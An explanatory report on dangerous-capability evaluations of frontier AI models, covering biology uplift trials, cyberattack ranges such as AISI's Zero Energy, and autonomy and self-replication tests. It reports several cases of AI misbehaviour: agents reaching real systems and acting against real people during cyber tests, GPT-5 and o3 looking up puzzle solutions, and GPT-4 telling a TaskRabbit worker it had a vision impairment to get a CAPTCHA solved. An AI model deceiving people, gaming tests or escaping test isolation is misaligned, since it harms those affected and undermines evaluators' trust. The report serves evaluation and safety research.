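Some tests are now too easy to distinguish recent models. Ho and Berg found that by mid-2025, models had nearly perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in biology. Many of those questions resembled a science quiz, and one set used errors that its makers had inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. But in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world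 risks.

Evaluators are also making the tasks more like laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test for OpenAI in which the outside group Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and carry out changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms, entirely in simulation. The test therefore could not show whether a person following the model's advice would succeed.

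Bad advice can stop a novice before a lack of manual skill does. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models from mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice to participants in a laboratory trial. This is less surprising given the VCT scores from that period, when o3 beat the average expert by a wide margin but got more than half the questions wrong.

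## Trials that measure whether AI helps people do biology

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do a task. Some participants attempt the task with AI and others without it, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Novices in the trial often got bad advice, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the main tasks. Trials done on a computer with much the same models have found large gains.

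### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign participants to the groups at random. If people could choose, the ones who chose AI might be more motivated or better at biology, and their advantages would be mistaken for an effect of AI. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and those shrink as the groups get bigger.

The comparison group can use the internet but not AI. A would-be attacker already has search engines, journals and instructional videos, so comparing AI users with people who had no help would exaggerate what AI adds. Keeping AI away from this group takes some effort now that search engines show AI summaries. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, told participants to use a search tab without the summaries, and Active Site blocked AI tools on its network and devices. Four of Active Site's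 76 internet-only participants still admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

The people who grade the results should not know which group produced them. In Active Site's trial, participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers mixed samples from both groups before passing them on. After the trial ended, the researchers decided they had set the pass mark for one task too high. They lowered it before they learned who had been in which group, so they could not have moved it to favour either one. Participants always know whether they have AI, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and some may try harder or feel more confident as a result.

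Researchers also choose the main outcome in advance, because a long trial produces dozens of comparisons and a few will look impressive by chance. Active Site publicly registered its main outcome before participants started work.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Early trials asked people to write plans for a biological attack. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, teams playing the attackers wrote plans with or without AI, and experts judged whether the plans were viable. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability. The study tested two models with a few dozen participants. Teams scored slightly lower with one model than with the internet alone, and slightly higher with the other. Participants used the public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the result reflects the models'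 safeguards as well as their knowledge.

OpenAI ran its own study, also in 2024, to test whether a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards helped 50 biology experts and 50 students with similar written tasks. On a ten-point scale, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies were so small that they could have missed a moderate effect, and both tested models that are now far out of date.

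Unlike those two studies, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested people in a laboratory. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work attempted a three-day exercise with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate.

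The pilot was better at showing how AI advice goes wrong. While designing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and sound, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should concentrate on observations like this and not aim for statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. That is reasonable advice for a study of ten people, but a government cannot learn from a list of mistakes how much more likely a novice is to succeed with AI. Measuring that required a much larger trial.

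### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had safety training and, before random assignment, a four-hour lesson in using AI.

After that, Active Site gave the participants goals but no instructions. They had to work out which equipment to use and which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The 77 people in the AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

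The tasks were harmless stand-ins for parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

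The table gives the success rates for each task, which come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
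| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was larger, at 79.7% for the AI group against 62.5% for the other group, and statistically significant (P = 0.025).

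The result for growing cells is a reason to suspect that AI provides a real benefit, but it does not prove it, because the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be up to about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have used the cell-growing result to announce that AI significantly improves laboratory skills.

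To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead at many steps. In an analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

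Finally, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but AI could also slightly reduce a novice's chance of success. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

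### What the null result rules out

With only nine successes in total, one or two lucky participants could have put the AI group ahead. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect, and it depends on the number of participants, the success rate without AI and the size of the effect.

Suppose that AI really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

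*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 250

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive in a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the two success rates would vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. Active Site had less than a third of the people needed to detect a doubling reliably.

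The trial was designed to detect a much larger effect. Pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a gap that wide. The tasks turned out to be harder than expected. Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have put the AI group's success rate at about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have put the rate at about 17%.

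The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 2% to 13% for the AI group's success rate. That range is far below the 40% in the trial's planning assumptions, but its upper end is twice the internet group's rate.

The result also applies only to mid-2025 models and to novices with 156 hours in the laboratory. An attacker could spend longer and could study at home, which the trial forbade. But in some ways the participants had it easier than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory with all the materials and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. Completing all three core tasks therefore did not show that someone could set up a laboratory and make a virus alone.

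### What forecasters expected

The outcome surprised most people who tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

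The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group. They mainly overestimated how well novices would do without AI. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. They were nearly right about the internet group but still expected AI to double the success rate. The subgroups were small, so this ranking is uncertain.

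Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that accidental or deliberate human action would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the respondents' median estimate was 0.7%. They thought even a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk, presumably because so much else has to happen before an outbreak.

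### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

AI's limited help to the novices has two main explanations. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot pass on in text. The other is that the chatbots gave wrong advice. If the second is right, newer models could help more because their advice may be better, though they still will not give novices the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

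The DNA task offers a way to separate problems with planning from problems with manual work. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. AI should be most useful at this planning stage. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 assembled the DNA successfully, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the manual work.

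But many of the 56 had also ordered other pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, checked the participants' notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. They counted 29 people whose final attempt could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

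AI errors may not have caused all 31 of the unworkable attempts. Some participants may have asked poor questions or ignored good answers, and some would have failed in the laboratory anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case 41% is too optimistic for the others. Testing whether AI misled people more often than the internet did would require the same count for both groups. Still, the conversation records support the idea that model errors contributed. Hong and colleagues reported that the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and supplies.

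By a rough calculation, if better advice had led all 60 to make a workable choice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA, twice the actual number. The main outcome, completing all three core tasks, would have changed less. Only 18% of the AI group produced the harmless virus, so even if everyone had assembled the DNA, no more than about 14 of the 77 could have completed all three.

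Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and could recommend the correct pieces and method. They also handled poorly written prompts much better, which matters because novices often do not know which details to include. The comparison covered only the models' advice, so another trial would be needed to show whether better advice helps more people complete the laboratory work.

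Part of the evidence that tacit knowledge matters comes from what participants found useful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, by watching someone than by reading. During the trial, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

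Jia, Bostock and Mak object in a SecureBio essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including high-schoolers, enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

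Those students mostly had teachers, so their success is weak evidence about people working alone. The Active Site trial is a better test, and its evidence is mixed. In the internet group, 55% grew cells without a mentor or AI, even though the researchers had expected this to be hard because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. That result supports Jia and colleagues. But at most 18% of either group produced the harmless virus, even with DNA supplied by Active Site.

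The two explanations also overlap, because novices can't easily tell bad advice from good. As models make fewer mistakes, a novice needs less expertise, even if the manual work is just as hard.

Participants' skill at using AI might be a third explanation. Some barely used it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs can help diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

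### Larger gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices difficult biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered many written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each. The AI models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Active Site's participants also had access to these models, so a difference in model generation cannot explain why the two studies' results were so different.

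In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often, but still wrong more than four times out of five. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

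On the virology question set VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while the experts averaged about 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The experts had at most half an hour per question, so their scores do not show how well experts could do with more time.

AI did not help on the task closest to planning a laboratory project, a long virology exercise. The novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Everyone was given the key scientific paper and did not have to find it, so there may have been less for AI to help with. Some of the models also refused to help, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is weak evidence that AI is useless for such work, but it shows that the large average gain does not extend to every task.

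Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Participants sometimes rejected correct advice, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. An attacker who copied the model's answers might therefore have done better on these tests than most participants.

AISI also reported a large gain on a written task. Novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with novices who had only the internet. This is an odds ratio too, so if, for illustration, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

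A task on a computer is complete once the person gives a correct answer, but a novice in a laboratory must also recognise that the answer is correct, carry it out without spoiling the materials, and then do the same for the next step. A model can therefore greatly improve people's written answers while barely changing how many of them finish a laboratory project. Findings of both kinds are compatible, and the laboratory trial is more direct evidence of what novices can make.

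### Experts and the next trials

People with laboratory training might also misuse AI. They need less help than novices, can ask better questions and are more likely to spot a wrong answer. If bad advice and a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back, experts might gain more from the same model.

The main evidence on whether AI helps experts comes from AI companies. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In its 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists planning for a catastrophic biological scenario averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. These were written exercises, and the companies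 chose the tasks and published the results. As of mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of whether AI helps experts in a laboratory.

Such a trial would be harder to run, one of the Active Site trial's authors writes in an article for METR, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Studies of potentially dangerous research also need closer oversight. The author wants pilot studies to begin now, and trials in general to run about twice a year.

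People who can organise these trials are scarcer than the money to fund them. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, but it took four organisers more than a year. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, was one of the trial's three funders and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

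The other problem is that new models come out faster than trials can test them. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. The forecasters had predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They knew how few people had succeeded in 2025, but did not have the later evidence that many participants had been working with the wrong pieces of DNA.

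## Tests of cyberattack ability

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so tests of it come closer to the real harm than biology tests do. Making a biological virus requires a laboratory and hands-on skill, which a model cannot supply. A model attacking a network only has to send commands to other computers, and in a test it sends much the same commands to much the same software. Evaluators can watch an entire attack on a copy of a company's systems without harming anyone.

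Cyberattack tests need to stay separate from the outside world, and in 2026 some didn't. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. Britain's AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its own tests in July had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Biology question sets don't carry this risk, because the model only answers questions.

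### Puzzles and simulated networks

Most cyber tests take one of two forms. One is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text, called a flag, in one self-contained system. UK AISI rates each puzzle by the experience a person would need to solve it, from less than a year for apprentice-level puzzles to typically more than ten years for expert-level ones. The rating gives a rough idea of whose work a model could do, but AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time, and easily finish others that people find hard.

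Puzzles also test skills in isolation. UK AISI began by adapting public puzzles, but found that they were too simple and unrealistic, and that they represented defenders' monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). Models can also look up the solutions to public puzzles. CAISI caught GPT-5 doing this three times and o3 once on a well-known set of 40 puzzles.

AISI therefore built its own cyber ranges, in which a model has to complete a chain of steps. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. AISI grouped the range's 32 steps into nine milestones (McFadyen et al.) and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

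When a task has many steps, small changes in reliability at each step greatly affect how often a model finishes. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting each of the 32 steps right and can't retry. It would finish 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real agents can retry and take different routes, so the relationship is looser, but a modest improvement in a model can still turn a range that no model finishes into one that it finishes often.

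### The trend to the end of 2025

In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks. Two years later they succeeded on 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. The tasks that models could complete half the time would take an expert under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months and called that doubling time an upper bound, so the real pace may have been faster.

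Models did much worse on cyber ranges. AISI published results for the first three of nine flags in one range, testing each flag separately. Models were getting better at finding the first, which was the easiest, but they rarely found the other two. At the end of 2025, it was reasonable to conclude that models had useful hacking skills but could not sustain an attack, though that conclusion held for only about four months.

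### What changed in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. It completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

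The first version failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through to reach the equipment, so AISI cautioned that the failure was not good evidence that the model was weak at industrial attacks. A later version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. No human guided the models during these attempts, but AISI had told them to attack and had given them access to the network.

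AISI's puzzles were also too easy to measure the limits of either model. Mythos Preview solved the six longest, which take experts at least eight hours each, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token cap. The longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours, so the set can't measure how well either model would do on work that takes several days. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described the same problem across the field, quoting a warning from Stanford that tests meant to last for years were "saturated in months".

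In the US government's tests, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal at solving puzzles, but Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning a flaw in real software into an attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of difficult puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap that chance could explain. On ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7%, far more than chance would produce. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and awards points for how powerful an attack the model can build from it. These results only partly support an objection reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that the alarm about Mythos Preview was excessive because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests.

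CAISI used a simple harness for both tests and limited each ExploitBench task to 300 messages from the model. The companies switched off the filters around their models, but the models still had a trained tendency to refuse. The scores are therefore lower bounds on the models' ability.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must gain administrative control of the research systems.

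Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test, Zero Energy, took five months to create. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

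Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability. At 95% confidence, they rule out a true success rate below about 78% (0.05^(1/12)) in this setup. The GPT-6 Astra result is slightly weaker evidence because it excludes runs that did not finish.

The range results in the table come from AISI, its December report and, for the Chinese model Kimi K3, a joint test by AISI and CAISI (2026). No human helped the models during the attempts.

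| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Budget or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
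| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | Median of $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of 73.1 million tokens and $168 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median times as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The models had no list of steps to follow. They formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This makes it unlikely that they were only repeating attacks from their training data.

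### Tests on real products

Ranges are networks built for testing, but the security company Irregular also tests models on current software and devices that anyone can buy or download, with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which Irregular produced with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 such tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a layer of the browser's protection, so the flaw would not be enough to take over an ordinary copy.

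Irregular sorts these tasks by how hard it predicts they will be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top group, called "elite". Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the predictions are at best a rough guide to difficulty. In a separate test of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular does not state a token budget or the number of attempts per task, so its percentages are hard to compare with those of other evaluators.

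Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. According to Constantin, AISI said that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level.

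Zero Energy is evidence for the condition about new attacks, but the evidence for the condition about unknown flaws is weaker. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two evaluators seem to disagree about the same model, but they may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy follows many recommended practices but lacks some protections, and Irregular does not define "fully hardened".

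### How far behind downloadable models are

The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed that these abilities spread quickly to downloadable models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Four closed models that were already public had finished the range in earlier tests, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

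Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but all its points came from partial progress, so the score does not mean it could carry out about a third of the attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program they like on the target. The best models achieved that outcome for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI gives each model an ability score *a* and each task a difficulty score *d*. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so that

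chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

A model with the same score as a task solves it half the time, and a model that scores 400 points higher than the task solves it 91% of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. Kimi K3's score is less certain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

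In July, AISI estimated that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the gap had stayed about the same. On three new ranges with better security, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, did about as well as a closed model from June. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. If the gap doesn't change, people will be able to download a model with cyber abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's in the first half of 2027.

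### Which objections still stand

The 2026 results largely resolve the most basic complaint about The Last Ones, which is that its designers planted the weaknesses. A model that finds a planted route shows that it can find routes, but a real network may not have one. Nobody planted a way into Zero Energy or into the products that Irregular tested. Zorz reported that a misconfigured router made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended, because it let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI had not put that mistake there for the models to find, and real networks contain mistakes too.

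The lack of defenders is a more serious objection. Nobody monitors the network in The Last Ones, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy partly fixes this with software that automatically detects and blocks suspicious activity on its machines, but it has no security team, human or AI, to investigate and remove the intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team plenty of time to respond. Many smaller organisations have no such team, so the result applies more directly to them than to a bank.

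Tests that involve defenders or detection are less alarming. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) added AI defenders to a range, and in two of its setups they kept every flag from the attacker. That was before the Astra models came out, so the defenders might do worse now. Of the three skills Irregular tested, evading detection matters most against a live defender. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at it 52% of the time, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, though it had perfect average scores in the other two skills, attacking simulated networks and exploiting flaws. There were only 22 tasks across all three skills, so the evasion figure is imprecise.

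In cyber tests, a model also knows exactly what counts as success. A flag is either right or wrong, while a spy looking for trade secrets has to decide which of many files are worth stealing. Zero Energy removed the intermediate flags and gave the models only a final goal, so they had to judge whether they were making progress. That goal was still narrow and easy to check, which AISI lists among the test's limits. This limit matters little for attackers who get equally clear feedback.

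Finally, Zero Energy is not much like the average company. It is small, has no real users and no old, neglected systems, and doesn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. It also lacked recent security updates, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection that did not work in the simulation. Some of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but others may have made it harder, because intruders often get in through careless users and neglected systems.

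AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff knew the system and worked with the models, so this was much easier than attacking it from outside. Still, the exercise suggests that models can help find flaws that the owners of a defended cloud system have missed.

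### From a solved range to real damage

A model that completes a cyberattack alone has already done most of the work for its user, whereas a biology result needs an uplift trial to show whether a person could use the model's ability. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and AISI expects that a person steering the agent could get better results. The range results are therefore closer to the minimum a skilled attacker could achieve with the same model in the same network.

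AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what members of the public could do with the models only if those safeguards fail. Kimi K3 has hardly any safeguards to defeat.

The attacker would still have to choose a target, gain a first foothold and turn control of a network into money or disruption. The Last Ones skips the step of gaining a foothold, and Zero Energy supplies a connection to the network. None of the ranges tests whether an attacker could collect a ransom or avoid arrest. To cause harm on the largest scale, an attacker would have to hit many organisations at once or disable something many people depend on. Cooling Tower is the only one of these ranges with industrial equipment, and it is undefended.

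A typical success costs $168, so price is not much of an obstacle. A gang could try a hundred networks like Zero Energy for under $17,000. A defender could also pay $168 to find out how an intruder would get in. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which British officials used leading models to look for unknown flaws in the government's public code. The centre warned that a high test score does not necessarily mean that a model will find and fix real flaws, so it wanted to try the models on real code.

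Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI is disputed. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, so attacks would probably increase. Martin reported that software makers had by then been issuing fixes at record rates, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Zero Energy fell two months later. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their "risk calculus".

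## Tests of autonomous work, self-replication and AI research

In the cyber tests, a person chose the target and told the model to attack it. Tests of autonomy measure how much a model can do with little or no human direction. Some test whether a model can copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, where nobody can easily switch it off. Others test whether a model can do AI research, which could make AI improve faster than companies and governments can prepare for.

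### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI listed some of the tasks, including running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, hiding the model's traces, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 proved "ineffective" at replicating on its own, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. Nobody had trained it for these tasks, so the test did not show what it could have done with such training.

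OpenAI briefly described an episode that became famous. GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. When the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. In *GPT 4 AI Hired a Human to Solve a CAPTCHA*, eTeknix wrote that the AI "simply paid a human". Boing Boing (2023) joked that with some cash and TaskRabbit, "apparently anything is possible".

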